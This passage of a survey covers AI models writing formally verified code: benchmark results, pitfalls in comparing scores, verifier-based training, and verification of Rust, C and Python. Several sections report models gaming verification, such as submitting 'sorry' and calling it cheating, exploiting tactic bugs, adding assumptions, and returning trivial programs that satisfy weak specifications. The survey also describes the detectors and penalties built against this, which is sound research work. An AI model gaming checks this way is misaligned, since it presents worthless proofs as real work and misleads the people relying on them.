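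The Lean team had a fix ready within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the bug. Since version 4.35, Lean has come with four extra kernels, including one that Claude wrote and proved consistent under expert supervision. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs them all (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). To pass this check, a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in every kernel.

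Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind a website written by an AI model. Every kernel accepted all 26 files in their current form, but two of the files as first published no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. The site's English text also had 13 statements that claimed more than the files proved, which the kernels couldn't have detected because they check only the Lean code.

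### How often models skip steps unprompted

Models use escape hatches unprompted. *FATE* (2025), a benchmark of algebra problems in Lean, records that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 submitted `sorry` as a proof with the comment "This is admittedly cheating". Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three of the same model's published solutions passed only because of a bug in a Lean tactic. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* calls added assumptions a common pattern of cheating in Verus but doesn't give a rate.

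Reported rates of cheating are low. Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, told agents not to cheat and gave them a tool that detects cheating. Each model then cheated in less than 1.5% of cases, usually when it couldn't find a proof. Vero's axiom check rejected 368 of 21,640 graded results, about 1.7%, and most of those used `native_decide`, which is a legitimate tactic in other settings. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample by hand and found no cheating beyond what their automatic checks had already caught.

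Even low rates of cheating can matter when tasks are hard. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unfinished in Vero at its highest reasoning setting, the grader rejected 14% as attempts to cheat. Suppose a model honestly proves 10% of a difficult set of tasks and cheats on another 2%. Without a detector, one in six accepted proofs would be worthless. Training can make this worse, since Tan found that rewarding verifier acceptance also rewards trivial programs that satisfy weak specifications.

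## How well models do and how to read the scores

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) lists 4.9% as the best first-attempt score from 2025 on VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks. The paper's own system, EasyProver, settled all 189 in October 2026. Much of this change is real progress, but the two scores also differ in what counted as success, how long the model could work, and what tools it had. Most published scores differ in these ways, so scores alone rarely show which system is better.

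### What the model receives and what it writes

*P³* (2026) sorts benchmarks by which parts of a verified program the model has to write:

- **Proof only.** The model receives a specification and a program, as in DafnyBench, VeruSAGE-Bench and VeriSoftBench.
- **Code and proof.** The model receives a specification, as in the vericoding benchmark, *AlgoVeri* and Vero.
- **Specification, code and proof.** The model receives a plain-language description, as in VERINA, CLEVER and VerifyThisBench, which covers several languages. VeriContest tests this too, and also tests each part separately.

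Researchers often run only part of a benchmark, so you can't tell from its name what a score measures. EasyProver's scores on VERINA and CLEVER are for writing proofs about existing programs and specifications. EasyProver also started from existing programs and specifications on *AlgoVeri*, where it settled all 77 tasks, but the models in that benchmark's original tests had to write the program as well.

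The table gives the best recent results. Two come from *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art*, a report by the company Logical Intelligence on its own prover. "Resolved" means that the system either proved or disproved the statement.

| Benchmark | Date | Language | Size | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
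| DafnyBench | June 2024 | Dafny | 782 programs | 92.7% for one system (Breen and colleagues) |
| VERINA | May 2025 | Lean | 189 tasks | All resolved, proofs only (Ganguly and colleagues) |
| CLEVER | May 2025 | Lean | 161 tasks | 113 of 143 resolved, proofs only (Ganguly and colleagues) |
| Vericoding benchmark | September 2025 | Dafny, Verus, Lean | 12,504 specifications | 82% in Dafny and 44% in Verus for nine models together (Bursuc and colleagues); 95% of 423 Lean tasks (Yao) |
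| VeruSAGE-Bench | December 2025 | Verus | 849 tasks | 94% (Yang and colleagues) |
| VeriSoftBench | February 2026 | Lean | 500 tasks | 94% of a set of 100 (Logical Intelligence) |
| VeriContest | May 2026 | Verus | 1,006 problems | All proved, after translation into Lean (Serbanuta and colleagues) |
| Vero | August 2026 | Lean | 43 repositories | 27 complete (Ye and colleagues) |

The CLEVER score covers 143 of the 161 tasks because the other 18 didn't translate to the version of Lean that EasyProver uses. Counting those 18 as failures would lower EasyProver's score from 79% to 70%.

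### The vericoding benchmark's 82%, 44% and 27%

Bursuc and colleagues assembled their benchmark in September 2025 from earlier verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of numerical libraries. They deleted the programs and proofs, and had models translate many of the specifications between languages. The benchmark has 7,141 specifications in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. The team left some faulty specifications out of the tests but kept them for research on repairing specifications. Each model had five attempts at most tasks.

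The headline figures count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it:

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

A user could get the higher figure in practice, since the verifier shows which answer is right, but would have to pay for up to 45 attempts on most tasks.

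The three languages also had different tasks. Some specifications were successfully translated into one language but not another, and some tasks with the same name have unrelated specifications. For example, the Lean versions of the HumanEval problems come from CLEVER, for which experts wrote the specifications separately. The nine models together solved 8.1% of those problems, compared with 93.2% of the Dafny versions.

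The Lean figure of 27% depends heavily on which tasks are included. About a quarter of the Lean tasks describe NumPy functions in a style that relies on `mvcgen`, which was then new, and the models solved only 7.6% of them. Without these tasks, the Lean figure would be about 33%. Bursuc and colleagues also reported separately on 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, of which the models solved 41.8%. Including those would raise the Lean figure to about 36%.

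Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean's score was low mainly because the models' Lean training data was mathematics rather than software, and partly because the model received the state of its proof only five times per task. Yao's experiment supports the second explanation, since GPT-5.4's score on Lean tasks rose from about 25% to 95% with reasoning, library search and more calls.

Adding a plain-language description of the task to the specification didn't help. On the tasks from VERINA, GPT-5's success rate in Dafny was 76.4% with the specification alone and 68.8% with both. The specification already contains everything the verifier will check, so a description can only suggest how to write the program, and these programs were easy to write.

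### Two scores on DafnyBench

In DafnyBench, the model must restore missing loop invariants and assertions. Bursuc and colleagues report a score of 96%, and Breen and colleagues report 92.7% for AxDafny, but AxDafny is the stronger single system.

The 96% is another combined score. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, verified 89%, up from 68% for the best model of June 2024. Some of the other models attempted only part of the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, attempted 437 of the 782 programs. AxDafny's score comes from one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, running in AxDafny's loop of up to 20 attempts.

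Even the 89% and 92.7% scores aren't directly comparable, because the number of attempts affects the results so much. Breen and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, a much newer model than Opus 4.1, verified only 54.6% of the programs in a single attempt. With AxDafny's repair loop it reached 88.9%, and 92.0% when it could also add helper lemmas, which the benchmark's usual rules forbid. A gap of three or four points between two papers could therefore come entirely from differences in the rules.

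### When the right answer is that the statement is false

Harmonic, an AI company, tested its prover Aristotle on VERINA's specifications and reference programs in late 2025. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 statements true and 23 false. *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) reports that it disproved the 23 by finding counterexamples. Harmonic's score of 96.8% counts both groups.

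Counting refutations is reasonable, since refuting a false statement is a correct result. But a refutation shows that the program doesn't meet the specification, so it measures something different from a proof. On the version of the benchmark that Harmonic used, a sound prover could prove at most 166 statements, or 88%, and would seem to stall there if it were scored on proofs alone.

Ganguly and colleagues use the same rule and don't separate proofs from refutations for VERINA. They do for NTP4VC, a set of 600 verification conditions from industrial-style tools, where EasyProver proved 588 and refuted 9.

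### VeriContest, from 14% to every problem

Xie and colleagues took VeriContest's problems from LeetCode and Codeforces. In the current version of the paper, GPT-5.5 wrote correct Rust from a plain-language description for 97.51% of the problems. It wrote a proof that Verus accepted for only 13.82%, even when given a correct program and specification. It produced a correct specification, program and proof together for 6.76%. The first results, from May 2026, were 92.18%, 13.95% and about 5%, respectively.

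For these scores, models get one attempt and no tools. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 20.5% with ten independent attempts, double its single-attempt rate, and 48.5% with ten rounds of repair. Its low score therefore reflects how rarely it could write a long proof without seeing an error message, more than whether it could find the proof.

Five months later, Serbanuta and colleagues reported proofs for every problem. They work for a company, Asymptotic, that makes a verifier for Rust, and used it in three steps:

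1. A translator or an agent rewrote each Verus specification in the verifier's own format.
2. Other tools translated the program and its specification into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems for 1,007 problems.
3. A fixed series of tactics tried each theorem, and agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved what was left. They could change only the proof, and Lean's kernel checked it.

One problem is to reverse the digits of a number. The program moves digits from one variable to another, so for 123 the pair of values goes through (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The agent found the invariant that finishing the reversal from any of these pairs gives the same answer, and completed the proof in about two minutes. The agent had not seen the benchmark's Verus proof, which uses essentially the same invariant.

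The run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of $1.20 per theorem. Serbanuta and colleagues also had Opus 5.5 write ordinary Verus proofs for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, to see how much of the improvement came from Lean.

| | GPT-5.5 in Verus | Opus 5.5 in Lean | Opus 5.5 in Verus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1,006 | 1,007 | The 50 with the longest proofs |
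| Checks allowed | 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Other help | One example from another benchmark | Free use of Lean, the problem's description, worked examples, earlier proofs | None |
| Accepted at the first check | 13.82% of problems | 71% of theorems | 36% of problems |
| Accepted in the end | 13.82% | All | 49 of 50 |

The paper credits Lean's feedback with removing the bottleneck, but the last column suggests Lean wasn't essential. A newer model, allowed up to ten checks but no tools, did almost as well in Verus on problems chosen for their long proofs. Lean's advantage over Verus is that its kernel can check the proof without trusting an SMT solver.

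"Every problem" also needs some qualification, because the agents proved restated specifications. The benchmark's tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007. An agent reviewed most of the others, though only a sample in some groups, and found none that were wrong or weaker. For 27 problems, the team changed the program or a helper definition so that it would translate, in one case replacing a floating-point square root with an integer one. The evidence that these changes preserved the meaning looks good, but it comes mostly from tests and reviews rather than proofs.

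Newer small models did well too. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 attempts at a sample of ten theorems, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at medium effort. Sonnet 5.5, at its lowest effort setting, proved all 50 theorems that had taken Opus the longest.

### A harder set from the same kind of program

Ganguly and colleagues built a new benchmark, AEGIS, because EasyProver could already solve nearly all the problems in existing ones. An agent writes Rust solutions to LeetCode problems, a tool translates them into Lean, and another agent writes statements to prove about them. EasyProver, running on Claude Fable 5 with 30 minutes per statement, proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 (52.7%). It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts.

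This is hard to reconcile with the VeriContest result, which also used competition problems translated from Rust into Lean. The VeriContest agents had worked examples and earlier proofs to draw on, which could have helped a lot. The time limit probably isn't the main reason for the difference, since nine in ten of the VeriContest proofs took under nine minutes. Some AEGIS statements may also be false. A model wrote them, a screening tool removed only those for which it found a counterexample, and EasyProver neither proved nor refuted 943 of them. The share of true statements EasyProver can prove is therefore at least 52.7% and could be much higher.

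A proved AEGIS statement may also cover little of what a program does. One program sorts the numbers at even positions in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order. Its theorem guarantees only that the program finishes without error and returns a list of the same length. The Lean proof took 307 added lines because it had to rule out a failure at every array access in six loops.

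### Vero and whole repositories

Ye and colleagues translated 43 software repositories into Lean for Vero, 30 from Python and 13 from Dafny, Verus and Rocq. The repositories contain 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications. An agent has 90 minutes per repository and must satisfy every specification, since a single unproved one could hide a bug. In a second version of the task, the agent receives the implementations and only writes proofs.

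GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting completed 27 of 43 repositories when it wrote both code and proofs, and 25 when it wrote only proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8 and 10, respectively. GPT-5.5 passed 87.3% of the individual specifications, and its failures were clustered in some of the repositories. If the failures were spread at random, far fewer than 27 repositories would be complete, since one of average size, with 63 specifications, would be complete only about once in 5,000 times (0.873⁶³).

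The failures cluster on specifications whose proofs need an invariant that the agents didn't find. One repository, a smart contract for a piggy bank, has 23 specifications. All eight combinations of model and task passed the same 17 and failed the same six. Each of the 17 describes a single call, for example that inserting a negative amount fails, and an agent can prove it by checking cases. The other six describe every state the system can reach, for example that the contract's own record of its balance always matches the blockchain's. Proving them takes an invariant, a property that every possible action preserves, and no agent found one.

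Ye and colleagues' analysis suggests that many of the failures occurred because agents lacked the right general statement to prove by induction. Specifications that called the same function repeatedly failed 11.7 percentage points more often, and proofs that needed long chains of lemmas also failed more. Specifications that mentioned another module were hardly harder than the rest. In their introduction, Ye and colleagues give a slightly different cause, invariants that span modules, but the general statements that agents lacked often happen to involve several modules.

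Agents could avoid some hard proofs by writing the code themselves. One repository assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, and its reference program uses an efficient but intricate algorithm. When agents had to verify that program, they passed 12 of 19 specifications. When they could write their own, agents in three of the four configurations wrote one that tries every assignment and keeps the cheapest, which made all 19 specifications provable. With 20 jobs, that program would have to compare about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments.

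One bad file can reduce a score to zero. Opus 4.8 passed 116 of 127 specifications in a data-compression repository when it was given the code. When it had to write the code itself, it left three functions empty, so the repository didn't compile and it passed none.

The models in these tests predate GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, which would probably complete more. But extra time alone seems unlikely to fix the piggy-bank failures.

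### Finding a benchmark's errors by proof

Faulty specifications lower scores unfairly, since an agent can't prove a false statement. Ye and colleagues therefore let agents submit a proof that the reference program violates a specification, in addition to the proofs of impossible or contradictory specifications mentioned earlier. People then compared each finding with the original source code. While building the benchmark, the team found 38 faulty specifications this way, in 9 of the 43 repositories, and corrected them before the reported tests. Eighteen were mistranslations and 17 lacked a necessary condition.

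One conflict was between two specifications for Base64, which encodes data as text and uses `=` as padding. One required the decoder to recognise `=`, while the other required it to reject every character between `9` and `A` in the standard character order, including `=`. Each looks right by itself, and human reviewers had approved both.

A program in another repository combines two lists of bits, and its specification requires the result to be as long as the first list. The program stops at the end of the shorter list, so it violates the specification when the second list is shorter. The team fixed the specification by requiring the lists to have equal lengths. For some related specifications, the team's first correction was also wrong, and a second agent found the error in an audit.

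Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 errors and Codex found 30, with 25 in common. If the two had searched independently, the usual estimate of the total would be 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40, leaving about two undiscovered. The agents probably miss some of the same errors, so more than two may remain.

### Proofs about real systems

VeruSAGE-Bench tests whether models can write proofs for systems that experts have already verified, including operating systems, a memory allocator and a storage system. Yang and colleagues took 849 functions and lemmas from eight Verus projects and removed the proofs. A task has 498 lines of specification on average, compared with 8 to 25 in earlier Verus benchmarks. Loop invariants make up less than 2% of the experts' proofs, so skill at finding them helps little on this benchmark.

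Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of the tasks in an ordinary coding agent. Sonnet 4.5 proved 81%, GPT-5 50% and o4-mini 17%. A specialised agent raised the scores of GPT-5 and o4-mini but lowered Sonnet's, apparently because a strong model does better when it can choose what to read and when to run Verus.

The 94% depends on help from the experts. In 460 tasks, the model received the statements of helper lemmas used in the original proof and could use them without proving them. When Yang and colleagues removed these lemmas, Opus 4.5's success rate on those tasks fell only from 92% to 87%, but it cost an average of $52 per task, about four times its average on the full benchmark. On the hardest project, a controller for the Kubernetes cluster-management system, it proved 41% at $96 each. The experts' proofs there often replace the desired invariant with a stronger one that each step preserves, which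 is close to what agents failed to do in Vero.

VeriSoftBench has 500 proof tasks from open-source Lean projects. On a set of 100, Logical Intelligence reports 94% for its own Aleph prover, 69% for Aristotle and 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. These scores call for some caution because the company is comparing its own product with rivals, and especially because the three systems may not have had the same budget.

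### What to check before comparing two scores

**Could the model have seen the answers?** VeriContest's Verus proofs have been public since May 2026, before Opus 5.5 came out, so they may have helped it in the Verus test. No Lean proofs of those theorems existed. The best evidence that memory isn't the main explanation for the scores is from VeruSAGE-Bench, which includes 157 tasks from a system that wasn't yet public. Opus 4.5 proved 93% of those, almost the same as its overall score. Sonnet 4.5's proofs also differed from the experts' proofs, with a median overlap of 6.5% between the lines each added.

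GPT-5.5 completed 2 of Vero's repositories for $928 at its default reasoning setting and 27 for $2,865 at its highest. A low score may therefore reflect a lower reasoning setting. Cost per completed repository matters more to a buyer than cost per attempt, and it fell from $464 at the default setting to about $106 at the highest.

Faulty specifications in a benchmark's tasks can raise or lower a model's score, and it is hard to know by how much unless someone has tested the specifications. If a model scores well above 88% on VERINA's original statements when it only has to write proofs, the tasks may have changed or the checker may have missed something.

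A score that combines several models can overstate how well any one of them does, especially when the models solve different tasks. Combining nine models added 15 percentage points in Dafny on the vericoding benchmark. It added nothing on Vero, because GPT-5.5 at its highest setting completed every repository that any other model completed. Its total was 33 different repositories across the two versions of the task.

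**Does the score count lemmas or finished software?** *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* reports that its agent proved 73–79% of the lemmas in three large Rocq developments on the first attempt. It also proved all 72 lemmas in part of a Lean port that had no earlier Lean proofs, in under two hours. In both cases, people had already divided the problem into lemmas and stated them. Vero's agents had to find their own lemmas, and GPT-5.5 completed 87% of specifications but only 63% of repositories.

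## Training models to write verified code

A model learns to write Python from millions of public programs, but far fewer verified programs exist. For *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) gathered the public Dafny code they could find and had only about 1,200 samples left after cleaning. Experts can't easily supply more. The paper cites an estimate that two computer scientists need about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 beginner-level programs.

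Verifiers can instead label training data automatically. A model can write any number of new programs, and the verifier accepts or rejects each one using only computing time. In self-training, developers keep the programs that verify and continue training the model on them, which is called fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward when the verifier accepts a program, and rejected programs also change the model.

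### Fine-tuning on programs that verify

In self-training, a model attempts a set of problems, a verifier discards the failures, and the model trains on the remaining solutions before trying again. SAFE, a 2024 system from Microsoft researchers, did this for Verus and also used the failed proofs to train the model to repair its own errors. AlphaVerus, from Carnegie Mellon in the same year, had a model translate Dafny programs into Verus and kept the translations that verified. It then used them as examples in the model's prompt rather than training the model on them.

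Both systems started from programs that people had written. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, had a model invent new problems as well. Each round of their self-play has four steps:

1. A proposer reads 12 existing specifications, labelled by how often the solver succeeds on them, and writes new ones at a requested difficulty.
2. Verus discards the specifications that aren't well formed, which is about half.
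3. The solver attempts each remaining specification ten times.
4. The solver trains on one verified solution per problem.

The model had 3 billion parameters, and the first round started with 274 specifications. The team then tested the solver on 78 Verus problems from a different source:

| Method | Verified at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| AlphaVerus's prompting, no training | 6.5% |
| Self-training on the original problems only | 11.0% |
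| Self-play | 25.3% |
| Self-play without difficulty labels | 23.0% |
| Self-play with the same examples in every prompt | 20.3% |
| Self-play that trains on unverified solutions too | 11.3% |

Without the verifier's filter, the extra problems lose nearly all their benefit. Frequent updates also help. On the starting problems, adding 1,000 new specifications in one batch gave a score of 21.0%, while spreading them over five rounds gave 42.3%. The weakness is that Verus checks only the form of a proposed specification, so one that every program satisfies would pass, and the solver would learn little from it.

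*ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2025) used programming contest problems that come with Python solutions and tests. A model wrote a Dafny contract for each problem, then a program and a proof that the program met the contract. The pipeline succeeded on 47% of the easy problems and 20% of the hardest, and produced 2,751 verified programs from about 12,800 problems. The team also kept the failed attempts and their repairs, which brought the total to 19,385 training examples.

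Training on these examples raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate from 15.8% to 65.8% on 178 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The model had to write the specification, program and proof. On DafnyBench, where it only had to add the missing annotations, its success rate rose from 32.4% to 56.9%. The starting score overstates the model's ability, because 26.9% of the programs verify without annotations.

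Synthetic programs don't always help this much. In *dafny-annotator* (2024), training on synthetic programs alone raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate only from 15.7% to 27.7%.

Banerjee and colleagues used their DafnyPro system to train small models on the work of a larger one. They collected 31,000 examples from Claude's attempts, pairing each failed attempt with annotations that verified. They then fine-tuned two Qwen models and tested them on 197 DafnyBench programs left out of the training, with up to five attempts inside DafnyPro. The 14-billion-parameter model verified 70% of the programs, only slightly more than the 68% verified by the 7-billion-parameter model.

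They also trained a version of the larger model on plain-language explanations of Dafny's errors. It did slightly worse on the first attempt but better by the fifth, presumably because it made more use of the feedback. The 70% result comes from using the ordinary version for the first three attempts and the version trained on explanations for the last two.

### Acceptance as a reward

Self-training ignores rejected programs. Reinforcement learning uses them, usually through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an *advantage*: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight versions of `Largest` and Dafny accepts two:

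```
rewards:              1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0
average:              2/8 = 0.25
standard deviation:   √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433
accepted attempts:    (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
rejected attempts:    (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58
```

Training then makes every token in the two accepted programs more likely and every token in the six rejected ones less likely, in proportion to each program's advantage. If Dafny had accepted only one program, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. Training also limits how far each update can move a token's probability, so that one lucky program doesn't change the model too much.

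This update is imprecise because a rejected program may contain a good invariant, which the update also makes less likely. Over many groups, text that occurs more often in accepted programs than in rejected ones should still become more likely. Wilf and colleagues chose self-training partly because, when Verus fails to prove a correct program, GRPO would make the model less likely to write that program, whereas self-training would only lose one example.

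### When every attempt fails

If Dafny rejects all eight programs or accepts all eight, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Tan gives the probability of a mixed group as 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, assuming each attempt succeeds independently with probability p.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of eight that teach something |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
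| 1% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

At a 1% success rate, twelve of every thirteen groups are wasted. Many training systems drop the uniform groups from the update, but only after spending compute to generate and check the attempts. Choosing tasks that the model sometimes solves avoids this waste but leaves out the hard tasks that would be most useful to learn.

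Another remedy is partial credit. Ma and colleagues score a program by the weighted share of proof obligations it meets, and add a bonus of 2 if everything verifies. They fix the list of obligations before the attempt starts, because otherwise a model could add `invariant true` to a loop and get credit for proving it.

Suppose none of the eight versions of `Largest` verifies, but two prove one of the two postconditions and the other six prove neither. Scored only on postconditions, the two programs get 0.5 and the six get 0. The advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. A partial proof is therefore reinforced as strongly as a complete one would be, as long as no other attempt in its group scored higher. When another attempt does verify, the bonus raises its score far above that of the partial proof.

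When the task is only to write annotations, Ma and colleagues also check whether the model's annotations imply intermediate facts from a reference proof that the model is not shown. For the `Sum` method, one such fact could be `s == i*(i+1)/2`. A model that included this formula but omitted `i <= n` would fail to verify the method but still earn credit for the harder half.

They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, as an agent that could call the verifier for up to 20 turns, and tested it on DafnyBench programs it hadn't trained on:

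| Training | Annotations only | Program and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own solutions | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Reward only for full acceptance | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Partial credit helped little when the model wrote only annotations, but it helped a lot when the model also had to write the program. The untrained model could already solve two thirds of those tasks. Most of the room for improvement was in the remaining third, where every attempt in a group is most likely to fail.

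Fine-tuning on finished solutions made the model worse, which seems to contradict the results from ATLAS and DafnyPro. The most likely explanation is that those projects trained weaker models and included failed attempts with their corrections. An agent can't learn from a finished proof what to do after an error. The figures for the trained models are also somewhat inflated, because Ma and colleagues report whichever checkpoint did best on the test programs.

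Part of the 93.5% score comes from a second model trained only to write annotations. Whenever the main model submits a program, the second model rewrites the annotations, and the better of the two versions counts toward the score. Without the second model, the score was 88.7%.

### What several turns of feedback teach

Letting the model see the verifier's errors and try again gives it more chances of at least one success. Tan gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model up to four attempts per task. Success at the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each extra attempt cut that by a quarter. The share of test tasks that the model verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. (The thesis's summary gives the improvement as 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 9.7% belongs to a 7-billion-parameter model with one attempt and a different reward.)

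The model didn't learn much about repairing failed attempts. In a logged sample of 90 successful test runs, 87 succeeded on the first attempt. In more than half of the logged training runs where the first attempt failed, the model later submitted an almost empty program. Writing code that compiled was much easier to learn than writing code that verified. By the end, about 67% of the model's individual submissions on the test tasks compiled, but only about 10% verified.

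Tan's recursive inference, the system that splits Lean theorems, avoids this problem by leaving the model unchanged. The control program around the model determines what happens after a failure, and a separate evaluator stops lines of work that aren't making progress. The system did well on short tasks, but its early results were weak on 190 tasks from a project to verify a real Rust cryptography library.

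### How models exploit the reward

Partial credit can teach a model the wrong behaviour. In an earlier experiment, Tan gave a 7-billion-parameter model a reward of 1 for a verified program and 0.1 for one that only compiled. By the arithmetic above, when nothing in a group verifies, two programs that compile get the same +1.73 as two full proofs. The model drifted towards templates that compile.

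The average reward on test tasks still rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but the logged programs included trivial solutions. In a packing problem, the only postcondition was that the result be at least 0, and the model returned 0. In a problem about the area of a farm, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. A user might be happy with the second program, but a model learns nothing about programming or proof from writing it.

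The model hadn't changed either specification, so a check for tampering would find nothing wrong. Tan instead had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each task in a larger collection for difficulty, for faithfulness to the original request, and for how much of the answer its specification gave away. Only 1,149 of 2,334 tasks passed. When a model of the same size trained on those, its test reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. Some of the difference from 0.581 must come from the new tasks being harder, so it doesn't measure only how much the first model had exploited weak specifications.

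Weak specifications also get into synthetic data. Bakšys and colleagues noticed that each round of error correction tended to weaken the postconditions, because weaker ones are easier to verify. Without safeguards, their pipeline produced a method with no postcondition for a problem about arithmetic progressions. They therefore test each specification on known correct outputs and altered ones. Training without these checks lowered the model's score from 65.8% to 58.4% on tasks where it writes its own specification. On DafnyBench, which supplies the specification, the checks made almost no difference.

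Forbidden constructs are easier to deal with, because a program can search for them. Ma and colleagues set the penalties so that cheating always scores worse than an honest failure:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification intact | 0 to 1 |
| Verified after changing the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Skipped a proof step | −2 or less |

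Even giving up earns a higher reward than using an `assume`. But the audit doesn't screen the original specifications. Tan's filter, which also removes very easy tasks, rejected 149 of the 443 tasks that the vericoding benchmark takes from DafnyBench. Some of the programs counted in the 93.5% may therefore do very little.

### Do small specialised models still matter?

The French company Mistral makes the most prominent specialised model for Lean. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes a free model with 119 billion parameters, which takes little compute to run because it uses only 6 billion of them at a time. Mistral trained it with reinforcement learning in two settings. In one, the model repeatedly submitted a proof or disproof of a theorem and read Lean's errors. In the other, it edited files and ran commands in a repository, as a programmer would, and a version of SafeVerify made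 the final check. SafeVerify does much the same job as `comparator`. It guards against exploits such as buggy tactics and code that tampers with Lean's environment, according to its entry in Lean's package index (Reservoir's *SafeVerify*).

Leanstral was trained mainly on mathematics, but it has also been used on software. It used 2.7 million tokens to prove that insertion and deletion in an implementation of AVL trees, a kind of balanced search tree, take time proportional to the logarithm of the tree's size. Mistral AI also had it guess and test properties of code in 57 repositories. Of the 47 violations it reported, 11 were real bugs, and 5 of those were new.

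On tasks from a large Lean project, Leanstral solved 28.9% with one attempt each and 43.2% with eight. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39.6% at seven times the cost of the eight-attempt runs. The model that Ma and colleagues trained was also competitive with general models of early 2026 on the DafnyBench tasks that require both a program and a proof. It verified 93.5% of them, compared with 92.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 97.6% for Opus 4.7. When it had to annotate an existing program, it verified only 76.7%, well below Sonnet's 90.7% and Opus's 95.4%. Writing its own program probably lets it choose one that it can prove.

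Some of what it learned carried over to other tasks. Its success rate on short Verus tasks rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, although its training included no Verus. Another version trained on fixes to real Python projects, where it had to prove a small model of the required behaviour and repair the repository. The share of issues it fixed, as judged by the projects' own tests, rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Without the annotation specialist, the rise was too small to distinguish from noise.

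General models have since improved, and specialised ones soon become outdated. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen model verified 67.4% of its annotation tasks before any of this training, about the same share as DafnyPro's fine-tuned models. However, the test programs differed, and the Qwen model had 20 turns rather than five attempts. Swamy's group dropped its own training project for F* and later succeeded with general models.

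For anyone who can use a frontier model, a specialised one is rarely worth using for its quality. Price is also a weaker reason than it was, since Opus 5.5 proved the VeriContest theorems for a median of $1.20 each. A small model still makes sense for code that can't leave a company's own computers, or for checking so many properties that even a dollar each is too much. The training methods should outlast the small models, because a verifier's reward can be used to train larger models too.

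## Verifying code in Rust, C, Python and Ada

Few programmers write in Dafny or Lean. Most production code is in languages such as C, Java, Python and Rust, and much of it is too old and too widely used to replace. Someone who wants to prove something about such code has five options:

| Route | Tools | What the result covers | What it depends on besides the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotate the source | Verus (Rust), Frama-C (C), SPARK (Ada), Nagini (Python) | The source code, for every allowed input | The tool's model of the language, and the compiler |
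| Translate the source mechanically | Aeneas (Rust) | The translation, for every allowed input | The translator and the compiler |
| Check the source up to a bound | Kani (Rust), ESBMC (C, C++ and Python) | The source code, for inputs and loops within the bound | The tool's model of the language, and the compiler |
| Have a model rewrite the program | A language model with Lean or a similar tool | The rewritten version only | The rewritten version matching the original |
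| Verify the compiled binary | A formal model of the processor, in Rocq or Lean | The machine code, for every allowed input | The models of the processor and the operating system |

### Annotating the source

Annotation works much as it does in Dafny. Frama-C reads contracts from comments, which an ordinary C compiler ignores:

```c
/*@ requires n > 0 && \valid_read(a + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns \nothing;
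    ensures \forall integer j; 0 <= j < n ==> a[j] <= \result;
    ensures \exists integer j; 0 <= j < n && a[j] == \result; */
int largest(const int *a, int n);
```

The `ensures` lines match those in the Dafny version, but the `\valid_read` condition is new. A C pointer doesn't carry the length of its array, so the contract has to require that there are `n` integers to read. The `assigns` line means that the function changes none of the caller's memory.

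Nagini verifies Python code against contracts written as calls at the top of a function. It needs type annotations, which many Python programs lack. In *Prediction*, Willison (2025) mentions a JetBrains Research study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced promising results in Nagini, Verus and Dafny.

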